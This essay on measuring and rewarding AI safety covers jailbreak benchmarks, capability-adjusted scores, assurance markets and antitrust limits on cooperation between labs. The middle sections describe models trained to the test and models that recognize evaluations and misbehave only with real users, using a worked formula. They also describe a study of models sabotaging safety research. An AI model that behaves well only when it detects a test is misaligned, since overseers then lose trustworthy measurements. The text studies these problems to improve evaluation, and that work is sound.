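The evidence from jailbreaks is more encouraging. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, compares models' resistance to attack with their scores on GPQA, the science benchmark. More capable models tended to be only somewhat harder to break, and the speaker attributes most of the improvement to companies' effort and investment. This suggests that a company can improve its jailbreak score through safety work it would not have done just to make its model smarter.

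One solution is to compare models with others of similar capability. Suppose that, across many models, a straight line predicts the percentage of attacks resisted from the GPQA score:

predicted resistance = 50 + 0.4 × GPQA score

A model with a GPQA score of 90 is predicted to resist 86% of attacks, and one with a score of 70 is predicted to resist 78%. If they actually resist 88% and 86%, the first beats its prediction by two points and the second by eight, so the second developer has probably done more work on safety. The unadjusted figures still matter most to a customer, but the differences from prediction are more useful to a regulator or journalist who wants to know which company is trying harder.

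Neither figure accounts for the harm that a successful attack could cause. A jailbroken model with extensive knowledge of biology is more dangerous than one with little, even if both resist the same percentage of attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a FAR.AI ranking that comes closer to measuring this harm. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

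### Training to the test, and recognizing it

A developer can train a model on a benchmark's practice prompts until it refuses anything that resembles them. MLCommons discourages this and can permanently ban a system whose developer breaks its rules. It can also look for signs of such training by comparing a model's results on the practice and private prompts. With 12,000 prompts and 1% of replies in violation, the standard error is about 0.09 percentage points. If a model violated the standard in 0.5% of replies to practice prompts and 2% of replies to equally difficult private ones, chance could not explain the gap.

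Private prompts don't help if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. If it recognizes a share r of the test situations, misbehaves at rate e in those and at rate d otherwise, its measured rate is

measured rate = r × e + (1 − r) × d

Suppose model A recognizes 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time in the remaining tests and in ordinary use. Its measured rate of misbehavior is 1%. Model B never recognizes a test and misbehaves 2% of the time everywhere, including in tests. A gets the better score although it is two and a half times as likely to misbehave with real users. Competition could make this worse, because training that rewards good test results may also reward recognizing tests. Car emissions tests had the same problem when software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the tests and cut pollution only during them.

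Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while doing simulated work as a research assistant at an AI company. They also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. The researchers could read the full reasoning of the three Claude models but not that of GPT-5, so they could have missed it if GPT-5 had noted in its reasoning that it was probably in a test. A fair comparison of misbehaviour therefore needs equal access to the models' reasoning as well as identical scenarios.

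### Who would pay for more safety?

Businesses pay for evidence that AI products are reliable. MLCommons (2026) is creating an assurance programme for companies in fields such as finance, healthcare and manufacturing. In August, the accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced that one of its AI products had passed more than 900 technical tests and received a certificate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The tests covered problems that could directly harm KPMG or its clients, such as made-up facts and hidden instructions that hijack an AI system.

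Preventing a catastrophe is different, because most of the victims would not be customers. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in 10,000. The expected benefit to society is $100 million a year, ten times the cost. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected benefit is at most $5 million. A safety score would have to bring in at least another $5 million a year in profit for the safeguard to be worth it to the company. Buyers would provide that only if they were willing to pay for other people's safety.

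The Safety Index fits this explanation. Its experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind grades between B+ and B- for sharing information, but no company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns the control of very powerful AI. Companies may find existential safety harder, so the grades don't prove that weak demand is the cause. Car buyers have a more direct interest in ratings because their own safety depends on the car they choose.

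Large customers could make safety more profitable. The LessWrong post suggests that governments and big companies should refuse to sign major contracts without an independent evaluation. A government has the best reason to require one, because it would bear much of the cost of a disaster. Insurers have a similar incentive, but only for losses that their policies cover.

These demands achieve little if buyers accept any certificate, because developers can then choose lenient evaluators, and strict ones will lose business. Evaluators funded by the companies they test face more pressure to be lenient. Google and Microsoft, for example, back MLCommons' new assurance programme and also sell models. A buyer can avoid the problem by naming the test and the minimum grade in the contract. An evaluator that also insured the product would have its own reason to be strict, since it would have to pay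 if the product failed.

The post proposes letting companies help fund evaluators, alongside governments and donors, as long as no evaluator depends on a single funder and no company sits on its board. This would limit the power of any one company, but an evaluator that relied on five AI companies could still hesitate to publish a result that all five disliked.

### Antitrust limits on cooperation

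Companies may have to cooperate on a common safety test before they can compete on its scores. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may discourage this cooperation. The threat of an investigation can deter companies even if their cooperation would be legal. US agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors applied only until 2024, and Anthropic asked that year for new guidance on what AI companies may do together for safety.

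The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a test harness or testing each other's public models leaves each company free to decide what to release and what to charge. Exchanging details of unreleased models is riskier, because companies could use them to coordinate their products. An agreement to pause development above a certain danger level looks most like a restriction on output, which is one of the main concerns in antitrust law. Yet the companies that dropped their promises to pause on their own may be willing to pause only if their competitors do too.

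Felstead proposes clearer guidance from regulators and legal protection for safety cooperation, modelled on existing US laws for joint research and information sharing. The exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic shows that some joint testing is possible without these changes. Companies can also avoid much of the legal risk by letting an independent organization choose the tests, run them and publish the scores, because they don't have to agree on anything with each other.
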